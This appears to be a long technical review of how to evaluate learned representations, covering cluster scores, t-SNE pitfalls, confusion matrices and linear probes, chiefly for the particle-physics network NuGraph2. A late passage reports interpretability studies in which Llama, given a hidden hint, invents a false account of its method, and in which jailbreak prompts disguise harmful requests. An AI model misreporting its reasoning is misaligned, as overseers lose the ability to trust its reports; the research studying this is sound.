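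A low silhouette score may be the best that the data allow. *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (Sträng and Dinh, 2025) shows how to compute an upper limit from the distances alone. For each point, the method sorts the distances to all other points and tries every possible group size, assuming the most favorable case, in which the point's group consists of its nearest neighbours and all remaining points form the other group. No grouping can score higher than the average of the points' best scores. If this limit is 0.30, a score of 0.29 is close to the best possible. The true maximum may be lower than the limit, because the ideal groups for different points usually conflict.

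Researchers also draw conclusions from low silhouettes in language models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares the internal representations of true and false statements. For false statements that the model produces by a process similar to recalling knowledge, the silhouettes were 0.0022 and −0.0011 in two models, which the paper interprets as strong overlap with true statements. For another kind of false statement, they were 0.33 to 0.40. The higher scores are good evidence of separation. The scores near zero are consistent with strong overlap, but also with a narrow difference that a linear probe could find, as in the 30-dimensional example.

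### Where cluster measures have an advantage

Probe accuracy is less useful for comparing models when the task is too easy. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes linear probes for 164 concepts, fitted to copies of a model that its developers saved during training. Median accuracy was 65% before training and 99.8% at the first saved copy, so it could hardly distinguish later copies. The median gap between the two sides of each concept still changed, rising from 13.8 to 16.5 and then falling to 14.8.

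*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares linear probes with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely the groups in a cluster analysis match the true classes. A probe can use its labels to divide points that are spread out evenly and form no clusters. But once its accuracy reaches its maximum, it no longer distinguishes later layers from one another, while the Rand index can still change from layer to layer.

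Rautenstrauch and Ohler also found the adjusted Rand index more reliable than the silhouette for checking whether cell types remain distinct. The index could be used to test whether hits in NuGraph2 form natural groups without any labels, which the probes don't address. This would be useful to someone who wanted to sort hits with a clustering algorithm, but it is less relevant to whether the semantic decoder can classify them.

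### t-SNE and UMAP

Many researchers plot a latent space with t-SNE or UMAP instead of PCA. These methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together, and can bend or stretch the space to do so. Their plots often have clearer clusters than a PCA plot, but a gap in the plot may be much larger than the corresponding gap in the data.

t-SNE converts distances into probabilities. For points i and j at distance d_ij, it computes

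p(j given i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / (sum over all other points k of exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²))

where σ_i sets how far point i's neighbourhood extends. It then arranges the points on a flat page so that similar probabilities, which it computes from distances on the page by a different formula, match these as closely as possible.

If a constant C is added to every squared distance, each exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels out. The probabilities and the picture stay the same, but the distances become more nearly equal, so the silhouette falls. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that the same picture, even one with two perfect clusters, can come from data whose groups are strongly separated or barely separated. They demonstrated it on measurements of 2,638 cells by constructing a second dataset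 with much weaker clusters and an essentially indistinguishable picture.

The 29 shared axes in the earlier example have a similar effect, since they add about 58 to every squared distance. Adding a constant would not affect t-SNE, but this amount varies between pairs of hits, with a standard deviation of about 15, much larger than the difference of 4 between the classes. The t-SNE plot might therefore not show the separation either, even though a linear probe finds it easily.

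t-SNE can also hide clusters and outliers. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. They then added a single point at the centre of the data, and the groups disappeared from the picture. In so many dimensions the points are nearly the same distance from one another, so the centre is the nearest neighbour of most of them, and t-SNE pulls them towards it. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP had some of the same problems in their tests, although one added point affected it less.

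Repeating the projection is not a sufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the clusters can change from run to run, while on others the picture is extremely stable even though it fits noise. Its example of a misleading picture is a UMAP plot of genomes from a US study that aims to sequence a million volunteers. Coloring the plot by self-reported race made the groups look sharply distinct. De Bodt and colleagues explain that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between the two clusters.

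Voetberg and colleagues avoided these distortions by using PCA, but PCA pictures can also be overinterpreted. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), scientists use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, and they frequently use pictures made with such methods to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, sometimes in ways that may lead to spurious conclusions.

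### Finding unexpected groups

A picture can reveal groups that nobody has named or thought to test for, whereas a probe needs a concept chosen in advance. De Bodt and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". Some of them had found clusters of retracted papers in a map of scientific abstracts. Other projections have revealed duplicate samples, incorrect labels and differences between batches of measurements.

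They advise trying several kinds of projection, coloring the points by information that the projection did not use, and testing any hypothesis separately. For NuGraph2, an investigator could color hits by their position in the detector or by their number of edges as well as by class. If a separate clump consisted mostly of hits near one edge of the detector, the investigator could label such hits in events that were not in the picture and fit a probe to see at which stage the network begins to distinguish them. The events should be new because even random points can form a clump by chance.

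## What a confusion matrix already tells, and what a probe adds

NuGraph2 labels every hit, so an investigator can learn a lot about its concepts by counting its mistakes, without looking at the latent space. A confusion matrix shows these counts in a table, where each row is a true class, each column is a predicted class, and each cell holds the number of examples with that combination.

Aurisano and colleagues label each hit with the class that has the highest probability. They list the mistakes for an event in which a neutrino produced a muon, a kaon and a Lambda baryon. The interaction left 2,036 hits, and NuGraph2 mislabelled 107 of them:

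| True class | Labelled MIP | Labelled HIP | Labelled shower | Labelled Michel | Labelled diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIP | – | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| HIP | 0 | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 3 | 8 | – | 6 | 36 |
| Michel | 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 10 |
| Diffuse | 0 | 0 | 17 | 1 | – |

The dashes represent the 1,929 correct labels. Half of the mistakes are between shower and diffuse, mostly where a shower's deposits are sparse.

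### Precision and recall

Dividing a correct count by its row total gives the recall of that class, and dividing it by its column total gives the precision:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

For the Michel class, a false negative is a Michel hit that the network labels as something else, and a false positive is any other hit that it labels as Michel.

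Aurisano and colleagues found that, over the whole test set, NuGraph2 labels 4.7% of true HIP hits as MIP. It labels 11% of true Michel hits as shower, 10% as diffuse and 6% as MIP, so its recall for Michel is at most 73%. It labels only 0.65% of true MIP hits as Michel, but these mislabeled hits make up 26% of all its Michel predictions.

The last two figures are consistent because MIP hits far outnumber Michel hits. In Grizzi and colleagues' baseline version of the network, Michel recall was 0.75 and precision 0.60. Out of 100 true Michel hits, it would find 75, and it would give the Michel label to 75/0.60 = 125 hits. If 26% of those are really MIP, that is about 33 hits. For 33 hits to be 0.65% of all MIP hits, there must be about 5,000 MIP hits for every 100 true Michel hits. This estimate is approximate because it combines figures from two trained versions of NuGraph2.

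NuGraph2 labels 6% of Michel hits as MIP, but these hits make up only 0.1% of its MIP predictions. A physicist can therefore trust a MIP label much more than a Michel label, even though a Michel hit is about nine times as likely to be labeled MIP as a MIP hit is to be labeled Michel.

Precision also depends on how common each class is. If Michel hits were twice as frequent and nothing else changed, the network would find 150 of them and make the same 50 false identifications. Its precision would rise from 60% to 75%, and its recall would stay the same. A precision measured on one dataset may therefore not apply to another.

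NuGraph2's overall precision and recall are both 0.949. If these averages count every hit equally, both equal the accuracy whatever the loss function, because each wrong label is a false negative for one class and a false positive for another. They would then be a poor measure of performance on rare classes. Aurisano and colleagues instead attribute the match to the weighting of the loss function, and Nayak and colleagues give a similar explanation for NuGraph3.

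### Testing concepts without a probe

An investigator can test track detection by merging classes in the confusion matrix. Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2021), in *Neo*, treat the matrix as a table of joint probabilities, in which merging classes means adding their rows and columns. For the event above, merging MIP with HIP and the other three classes with one another gives:

| True group | Labelled track | Labelled other |
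|---|---|---|
| Track | Correct | 16 wrong |
| Other | 13 wrong | Correct |

Only 29 of the 107 mistakes remain, and the error rate falls from 5.3% to 1.4%. The other 78 were confusions within a group. So in this event NuGraph2 recognises tracks much better than its five-class accuracy suggests.

Merging can be just as informative with many more classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) examined image networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. More than 98% of the mistakes were between two natural things, such as plants and animals, or between two artefacts, such as vehicles and devices, so merging the classes into those two groups would remove those mistakes. The final labels alone are therefore strong evidence that the networks distinguish natural things from artefacts.

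Merging classes requires counts, because a simple average of their percentages ignores differences in class size. Suppose a network gives non-track labels to 2% of MIP hits and 6% of HIP hits. If 85% of track hits are MIP and the rest are HIP, the rate for all tracks is 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 6% = 2.6%, rather than the simple average of 4%.

To test track separation, the investigator can keep only the four cells where both the true and the predicted class are MIP or HIP. This sub-table is easy to misread because it omits track hits that the network labels as non-track. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 HIP hits as HIP, 5 as MIP and 5 as shower. The sub-table contains 95 of these hits, and about 95% of them are correct. If the network instead labels all 10 misclassified hits as shower, the figure rises to 100%, although the network still labels only 90 of the 100 hits correctly.

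*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar flaw in a score for image classifiers. The score averaged the severity of mistakes over the misclassified pictures only, so a model could improve it by making extra mild mistakes. For example, adding ten mistakes of severity 1 to ten of severity 6 lowers the average from 6 to 3.5. Some models that seemed to make milder mistakes had mostly just made more mild ones. The track-separation loss avoids this problem because it selects hits by their true class, so all 100 HIP hits count, whatever labels the network gives them.

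Voetberg and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing each class with confusion matrices could give a similar result to their latent space analysis. For the final stage, the confusion matrix is clearly better, because it also shows which classes NuGraph2 confuses with one another. They preferred the latent space because it let them follow the network's progress at each step, which a confusion matrix of the final labels can't show.

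### Looking before the final stage

A class may be easier to recognise in the middle of a network than at the end. Alsallakh and colleagues fitted linear probes to the features at intermediate layers of GoogLeNet. For a few visually simple classes, such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar", these probes were more accurate than the network's own output. The final confusion matrix would show only that the network performed poorly on ping-pong balls, while the probes showed that earlier layers had computed more useful features for them.

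Alain and Bengio's network with a dead first half is a more extreme case, since nothing in its final loss revealed the fault.

A probe also makes predictions, so an investigator can build a confusion matrix from them at every stage. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) did this for two image networks in *The Confusion is Real*. They fitted the probes to 80% of the training pictures and computed the matrices on pictures they had not used for fitting.

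In the earlier layers of a ResNet-50, the probes often mistook flatfish for men but did not make the reverse mistake. Many of the flatfish pictures showed anglers holding up their catch. An accuracy curve for all 100 classes would have hidden this confusion, and a curve for flatfish alone would not have shown which class the probes confused them with.

The final layer's matrix also showed that the network often confused maples with oaks. Most maples in the dataset had red or yellow leaves, while most oaks were green. Fröhlich and colleagues recoloured the leaves in five maple pictures and five oak pictures. This changed the network's answer from oak to maple in one maple picture and consistently lowered the probability of oak in the oak pictures. Ten pictures are a small sample, but changing the colour directly gives better evidence that the network uses leaf colour than the confusion alone.

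Language researchers have used the same combination. For *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) collected 1,128 questions at six levels of difficulty, from remembering a fact to creating something new. They fitted linear probes at each layer of four language models to predict a question's level. Accuracy first reached 90% between layer 2 and layer 11, depending on the model, compared with 17% for guessing.

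At layer 5, the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli take as a sign that the models represent the levels as a continuous scale. However, people also find neighbouring levels hard to tell apart, so ambiguous labels could produce the same pattern. The main exception was "apply" and "create", which the probes repeatedly confused even though they are three levels apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because both kinds of question are often phrased as instructions. If so, the probes relied partly on wording, which is not apparent from their high accuracy.

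Their cross-validation gave each question one prediction, from a probe not trained on it, so the matrix covers the whole dataset. Voetberg and colleagues also used cross-validation. If their probes learned all five classes, they could build a matrix for each stage of NuGraph2 without training anything new. These matrices would show, for example, whether the Michel loss falls in the early steps because the probe stops confusing Michel electrons with muons or because it stops confusing them with showers.

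### Fitting a new classifier

A network's final labels depend on its decoder as well as its representations. Aurisano and colleagues say that NuGraph2 mislabels MIP hits as Michel because of the class weighting in its loss function. That weighting affected the whole network during training, so the fault could lie in the representations, the decoder or both.

An investigator could check whether NuGraph2's decoder fails to use a distinction present in the final representations by fitting a probe to them with unweighted cross-entropy and comparing its confusion matrix with NuGraph2's. If the probe made far fewer false Michel identifications while finding a similar number of true ones, the representations would contain such a distinction. If it reduced the false identifications only by missing more true Michel hits, the two classes would probably overlap in the latent space, at least for a linear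 classifier.

The same question arises when the data are distorted. When Nayak and colleagues rescaled the charge and width of the hits, the recall of NuGraph3's filter decoder fell from 0.97 to 0.56, while its precision fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. The network rejected almost half of the real neutrino hits as background. The representations of neutrino and background hits may have become mixed, or they may have stayed separate but moved relative to the decoder's boundary.

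Suppose neutrino hits are centred on 2 along some axis, background hits are centred on −2, and the decoder accepts anything above 0. If the distortion lowers every value by 2, the neutrino hits are centred on 0 and the decoder rejects half of them. The groups are still as far apart as before, so a new probe could separate them equally well with a boundary at −2. If the distortion had mixed the groups instead, no new boundary would help much.

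The distorted hits keep their original labels, so such a probe would be easy to fit. Nayak and colleagues instead trained the whole network to handle the distortion, which brought the filter's recall back to 0.93. This solved most of the problem but didn't show whether it came from the representations or the decoder, because the training changed both.

Fröhlich and colleagues also fitted probes to the network's own predictions instead of the true labels, so that the probes learned to reproduce the network's output, including its mistakes. An investigator could fit such a probe to NuGraph2 after the second message-passing step and check whether it mislabels the same MIP hits as Michel that the network does in its final output. If it does, those mistakes are already predictable three steps before the end.

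A probe's confusion matrix shows how well a new classifier could tell the classes apart using the representations. A physicist who wants to know how often NuGraph2's labels are wrong still needs the decoder's own confusion matrix.

### Using the probabilities

A confusion matrix records only the most probable class for each hit, so merging the MIP and HIP classes in the matrix can leave out track hits that could be identified by adding the two probabilities. For example, suppose a muon's hit has probabilities of 0.28 for MIP, 0.27 for HIP, 0.35 for shower and 0.10 for the other two classes combined. It counts as "not a track" because shower is the most probable class, although its track probability is 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55.

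*To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) explains that how a classifier turns probabilities into an answer should match how the investigator scores that answer. If all wrong labels are equally bad, the classifier should choose the most probable class. If only the group matters, it should add the probabilities within each group before choosing. Karthik and colleagues give a similar example with four classes, in which "rose" is the most probable but "bus" has the lowest expected penalty when confusing distant classes is penalized more.

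The two methods can disagree about tracks only if no class has a probability above 0.5, because a class above 0.5 puts its group above 0.5 too. The problem therefore affects only uncertain hits. These may still account for many of NuGraph2's errors, since Voetberg and colleagues report that its mistakes usually occur when its predictions for a group of hits are uncertain and its labels are spread over several classes.

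Probabilities also show improvements that don't change the labels. If the track probability of a true track hit rises from 0.60 to 0.90 between two stages, its loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11. But the hit stays in the same cell of a confusion matrix that labels each hit by its more probable group, because that group is "track" at both stages. A stage curve can therefore keep falling after the labels stop improving.

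This advantage comes from the loss. At the final stage, an investigator could get it without a probe by calculating all three concept losses from the probabilities that NuGraph2's semantic decoder already provides. These losses would be harder to interpret than a probe's, though, because the class weighting in NuGraph2's training can make its probabilities for rare classes too high.

### What a score for one class leaves out

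The Michel loss and Michel recall both use only true Michel hits, so neither reflects false positives, even for a probe trained on all five classes.

Suppose a dataset has 100 Michel hits and 5,000 MIP hits, and a probe gives the Michel hits an average Michel probability of 0.6. With ordinary cross-entropy, the Michel probabilities over the training data must add up to 100, so the MIP hits share the remaining 40. The probe could spread this evenly, giving each MIP hit a probability of 0.008, or it could give 70 of them a probability of 0.57 and the rest almost zero. If it correctly labels 75 Michel hits either way, the results are:

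| | Spread evenly | Concentrated on 70 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Michel recall | 75% | 75% |
| MIP hits labelled Michel | 0 | 70 |
| Michel precision | 100% | 52% |
| Average loss on MIP hits, Michel against the rest | 0.008 | 0.012 |

The Michel loss can be exactly the same in both cases. Even the average loss on MIP hits barely changes, because only 70 of the 5,000 hits are false positives. Precision differs clearly between the two cases, so it is worth reporting at every stage for a rare class.

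Aurisano and colleagues also plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each class. The curve plots the share of true hits found against the share of other hits wrongly included, as the probability required for a label changes. Because the second share is a fraction of all hits outside the class, an error rate of 0.65% looks negligible even when those errors make up a quarter of the Michel labels.

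### Choosing a measure

For NuGraph2, the most suitable measure depends on the question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many of the true Michel hits does the network find? | Michel recall |
| How far can a physicist trust a Michel label? | Michel precision, on data with a realistic mix of classes |
| Do the final labels distinguish tracks from other hits? | Merged confusion matrix |
| How well can a probe tell MIP from HIP? | Track-separation loss over all true track hits |
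| By which step is a concept easy to decode? | Concept loss of a probe at each stage |
| Which confusions disappear between two steps? | Confusion matrix of a probe at each stage |
| Does a fault lie in the decoder or in the representations? | Confusion matrices of the decoder and of a new probe on the same representations |

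## What can be found beyond the labels in a dataset

Voetberg and colleagues prefer probes to cluster analysis partly because probes leave them "no longer constrained to just inherent labels in the dataset". A concept can go beyond the labels in several ways. This table lists them from the smallest departure to the largest:

| Where the concept comes from | Example for NuGraph2 |
|---|---|
| Regrouping existing labels | Is the hit MIP or HIP, or something else? |
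| Computing a property of the input by a rule | Does the hit have more than 12 edges? |
| Using a record that was never a training target | Did a muon or a pion leave this MIP hit? |
| Adding new annotation | Do two tracks cross at this hit? |
| Asking in ordinary language | "What is unusual about this track?" |

The true answer gets harder to obtain with each row. Regrouping needs only the labels, and applying a rule needs only the input. A record has to come from another source, such as the program that simulated the event. With annotation, the answer is unknown until a person examines the input. A question in ordinary language may have no known answer.

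The three concepts tested in NuGraph2 only regroup existing labels, and Voetberg and colleagues acknowledge that more arbitrary concepts may need extra labels. They also conclude that their method tests the latent space "beyond ideas directly instilled by the loss function", but their experiment doesn't show this, because NuGraph2's training rewarded it for making all three distinctions. It remains open whether NuGraph2 has formed any concept that its labels don't contain.

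### Patterns that a rule can find

The number of edges at each node would make an easy first test. Voetberg and colleagues found that roughly 30% of NuGraph2's nodes have more than 12 edges, so a probe that always predicted a 30% probability would have a loss of 0.61. The encoder processes each hit separately, so the loss there should be close to 0.61. The loss should drop after the first message-passing step, because NuGraph2 adds up the messages from a hit's neighbours, and that total generally changes with the number of neighbours. If it didn't drop, that would suggest a fault in the probes.

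*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested for more interesting rules in a network that plays the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides of the board. The network was a version of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and learns by playing against itself. It was trained to predict the winner of each game and the move probabilities from the search, so the labels didn't identify any patterns.

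Lovering and colleagues took nine patterns from guides for human players. In the simplest, the bridge, two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and connects the pieces. For each pattern, a program generated 2,500 boards of 9 by 9 cells. It placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and scattered enemy pieces around it. For counterexamples, it scattered the pattern's own pieces too. The team fitted linear probes to the board and to each of the network's eight layers, then subtracted from each probe's accuracy the accuracy of a control probe fitted to boards with consistently shuffled cells.

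The probes recognised most patterns well. The last layers were best when a pattern was already connected to the sides of the board, so that using it would win the game, and the middle layers were best when it was useful but not yet decisive. Lovering and colleagues suggest that an immediate win matters more directly to the next move, or that recognising one requires information from more of the board. The middle-layer result resembles that of Konz and colleagues, who found an image feature that peaked in the middle of a network. None of NuGraph2's three curves turns upward, but a concept from outside its labels might well produce one that does.

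One pattern that the probes recognised less well was the dead cell, a cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. Avoiding dead cells is sound advice for a human player, but the trained network still filled them in about 25% of the tests. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won game did not reduce its reward. A high probe loss for a concept that experts value may therefore mean only that the network's task didn't require that concept.

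Generating boards by rule gives exact labels with almost no effort, but many of these boards would never occur in a real game. A rule for NuGraph2 could avoid this by sorting hits in ordinary events, but the data would then keep the correlations those events contain.

### Finer classes than the network learned to predict

An investigator can hide some labels during training and probe for them afterwards to test whether the network learned those distinctions anyway. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) did this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained an image network called ResNet-18 on the five merged labels.

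The finer distinctions remained despite neural collapse. In this effect, the last-layer representations of all examples with the same label tend to shrink towards a single point late in training. The network's representations did form five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

To measure the match, Yang and colleagues divided each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels, and fitted a linear probe to predict the cluster. They then paired the clusters with the original classes in the way that gave the best score. The probe was right for more than 93% of new pictures, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes. A network that always recognised the merged class and guessed within it would have scored about 50%. The smaller clusters were still there when they continued training for 1,000 passes through the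 data.

These pairs made the test easy, though, because an airplane looks nothing like a dog. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 natural groups. In t-SNE plots of its representations, bicycles mixed with motorcycles but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. When the team merged the 100 classes at random instead, the classes separated much better. The plots suggest that a network is more likely to lose the difference between similar classes, but they don't prove that this one lost the difference between crabs and lobsters, since t-SNE can hide groups that a linear probe would find.

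Whether the finer clusters appear also depends on the network. Yang and colleagues found them in two families of image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. They also proved that a simple network separates subclasses that share a label, but the proof assumes conditions far from ordinary practice. In their example setting, a network whose inputs each contain a million numbers would have only about 83 training examples.

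*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses a different simplified network, and its result is less encouraging. Features shared by all subclasses appear in every example of a class, while a feature of one subclass appears in only a fraction of the examples. After training on coarse labels, the neurons that detect a subclass feature are weaker than those that detect a shared feature, by a factor of roughly the number of subclasses. A probe can compensate for a weak signal with a large weight, but only if the noise in the representation is even weaker.

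Training on coarse labels can also reorganise a representation, not just remove detail from it. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares an image network trained on 1,000 classes with a similar one trained on four broad groups. In a plot of the first two principal components, the four groups overlap in the first network and are separate in the second. This makes it hard to predict from the training labels alone which finer distinctions a probe can still decode.

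For NuGraph2, the obvious finer distinction is between the two particles in the MIP class, muons and charged pions. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss for fine classes in the same way as the chain rule splits the loss for tracks:

loss for fine classes = loss for coarse classes + loss within coarse classes

If NuGraph2 had separate labels for muons and pions, the last term would penalise it for confusing them. With a single MIP label, this term is missing, so any ability to tell them apart would be a by-product of learning something else. Muons and pions are also a similar pair, like crabs and lobsters, rather than a dissimilar one, like airplanes and dogs.

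### A proposed test: muons against pions

The records for such a test already exist. *MicroBooNE Public Data Sets* (Cerati, 2023) describes public files, with 753,467 events in the largest set. Besides the hits, the files contain the properties of the incoming neutrino, the simulated energy deposits behind each hit, and a list of the simulated particles. NuGraph2's labels are a simplified version of these records. In one event that Aurisano and colleagues describe, a pion scatters off a nucleus and produces another pion, which decays into a muon and finally a positron. The records distinguish all four particles, but the labels put both pions and the muon in the same class.

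The following procedure is a proposal, not a published experiment. It would test whether a linear probe can distinguish muon hits from pion hits using the representations of the fully trained NuGraph2.

1. **Select the events.** Use events that NuGraph2 did not train on, and keep only hits from the simulated neutrino interaction. The background comes from real recordings, so it has no particle records.
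2. **Label the hits.** For every hit with the true class MIP, look up which particle deposited the most energy. Discard the hit if other particles contributed more than 10%. Keep only muons and pions that came directly from the neutrino interaction, which leaves out muons from decaying pions.
3. **Match the tracks.** Muon tracks are often longer, and a probe could exploit this without detecting anything else about the particle. Pair each pion track with a muon track that has a similar length and angle, then take the same number of hits from each, at similar distances from the start.
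4. **Split the data.** Put 70% of the events in the fitting set and 30% in the test set, so that hits from one event never appear in both.
5. **Fit the probes.** Fit a single-layer probe with two outputs after the encoder and after each of the five message-passing steps. Fit another to the four original measurements of each hit.
6. **Score them.** Compute the average cross-entropy on the test hits. With equal numbers of muon and pion hits, guessing gives 0.69. To estimate the margin of error, resample whole events, because neighbouring hits are not independent.

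Matching tracks by length removes some useful information, because a track's length is a real clue to its particle. To measure how well NuGraph2 could identify pions in practice, an investigator should repeat the test without matching. The matched version is the stricter test of whether the network has learned anything besides length.

The stage curve could take several shapes:

| Loss from stage to stage | Most likely explanation |
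|---|---|
| Stays near 0.69 | A linear probe can't tell the particles apart at any stage |
| Well below 0.69 after the encoder, then flat | Single hits already differ, for example in charge |
| Falls during message passing and stays low | The surroundings help, and the distinction lasts to the end |
| Falls, then rises | The network forms the distinction and then partly discards it |

To estimate how much the network could have learned, an investigator could also train a second copy of NuGraph2 with muon and pion as separate classes and fit the same probe to it. Suppose the probe's final loss is 0.60 for the original network and 0.35 for the retrained one. The original then provides (0.69 − 0.60)/(0.69 − 0.35), or about a quarter, of the usable information that the same design provides when trained to separate the two particles. Without the retrained copy, a loss of 0.60 would be hard to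 interpret, because it could mean either that the network had not learned most of the difference between muons and pions or that the detector barely records one.

The number of tracks limits how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose the test set has 1,000 tracks of each kind and the probe classifies each track from all its hits together. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% would be clearly better than chance, but 51% would not.

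Muons and pions lose energy in much the same way, but pions interact strongly with nuclei, so their tracks are more likely to bend sharply or stop early. Most of the difference may therefore lie near the ends of the tracks. Separate curves for the last 20 hits and for the rest would show whether this is so, and would keep a strong signal at the ends from being averaged away.

The same records could show whether a track ends in a decay. This concept is closely related to the existing labels, because a probe could predict the decay from nearby Michel hits. The test should therefore use hits in the middle of long tracks. A low loss there would mean that information about the end of the track had reached distant hits, perhaps through hubs.

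Neither test would work on the cosmic-ray tracks in the background, because they have no simulation records. These tracks would need new annotation. A physicist could mark a few hundred cosmic muons that visibly end in a Michel electron, which would have the advantage of testing NuGraph2 on real particles.

### Asking in ordinary language

A probe with fixed outputs can test only the concepts it was trained on, so each new concept needs new labeled data. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, replaced the small classifier with a language model that answers written questions about another model's representations. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model.

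Their system has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compares the representation of each token (a word or part of a word) with 32,768 learned directions and keeps only the 16 strongest matches. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of trainable weights added, receives these matches and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick out information that is useful for many different questions.

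Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder received Llama's representations of 16 tokens and the decoder predicted the next 16, a task that needs no human labels. They then trained the decoder on questions about Llama's assumptions about its users, holding back two of the 80 user attributes, gender and age, for testing. After enough training, the system answered questions about these two about as accurately as LatentQA, an earlier decoder that receives the complete representations. An ordinary probe would need examples labelled by gender to answer questions about gender.

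The team also looked for information that Llama doesn't report when asked:

- **Disguised requests.** They used three kinds of prompt that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. For prompts that hid the request in a story about a dream, the decoder named the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. For another kind, it did more than three times as well when Huang and colleagues removed the 16-match limit, so the encoder had been discarding the relevant information.
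- **Secret hints.** They asked Llama for 50 large prime numbers and slipped the answers into the prompts as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked, Llama usually invented a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint far more often, and did best without the 16-match limit.
- **Implanted concepts.** They added a direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans, to Llama's representations. The decoder named the concept much more often than either LatentQA or Llama itself, although its training had included no representations altered in this way.

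Unlike these tests, many of the questions people would like to ask have no known answers. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, the reason it gave was usually the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. As further evidence, they point out that a direction associated with legal contexts was among the strongest matches for 48 of the 50 requests. This evidence is weak because the automatically generated description of that direction also includes full stops and references to future events. Requests about bombs and forged passports are also naturally associated with the law, whatever the reason for the refusal.

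The arithmetic example is stronger. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and times and dates came up in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is independent evidence that dates play a part.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes other question-answering decoders, called activation oracles, for four language models. Their training data contained about a million examples. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of 10 hours on a single high-end processor. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also finds that the confidence an oracle expresses in words can be almost useless for judging whether its answer is right.

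An oracle's negative answer is no more reliable than a positive one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that after further training, an oracle can fail to report particular concepts even though the representation contains them. A linear probe for the same concept would be a useful check if labels for it are available.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for true answers altogether. One language model describes a representation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the representation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The score is

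fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the representations)

The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. In one test, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's representation partway through a poem indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into representations, and added the difference to the model's original representation. The poem then changed as intended about half the time.

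A description can score 0.8 and still omit something important. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' small network explained little of the variance, so a description could leave out a feature like it and lose hardly any reward.

The descriptions can also contain false claims, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that training doesn't reduce the rate of false claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that further training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Training the describer on all the representations that fit a description, instead of just one, slowed this increase without losing the gains in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language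 Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in other ways, but found that extended training can lower performance on some of their auditing tests.

These methods wouldn't transfer easily to NuGraph2. Their decoders start as copies of the model under study, which already produces text, while NuGraph2 produces only class probabilities. Someone could train a separate language model to accept hit representations, but its training answers would have to come from the same labels and simulation records that an ordinary probe can use directly. For a physicist with a specific question, the probe takes less work and its errors are easier to count.

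### Domain knowledge and foundation models

Voetberg and colleagues suggest that probes could show whether a network is gaining knowledge of its field, and even whether it has properties similar to those of a foundation model. A foundation model is a network that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

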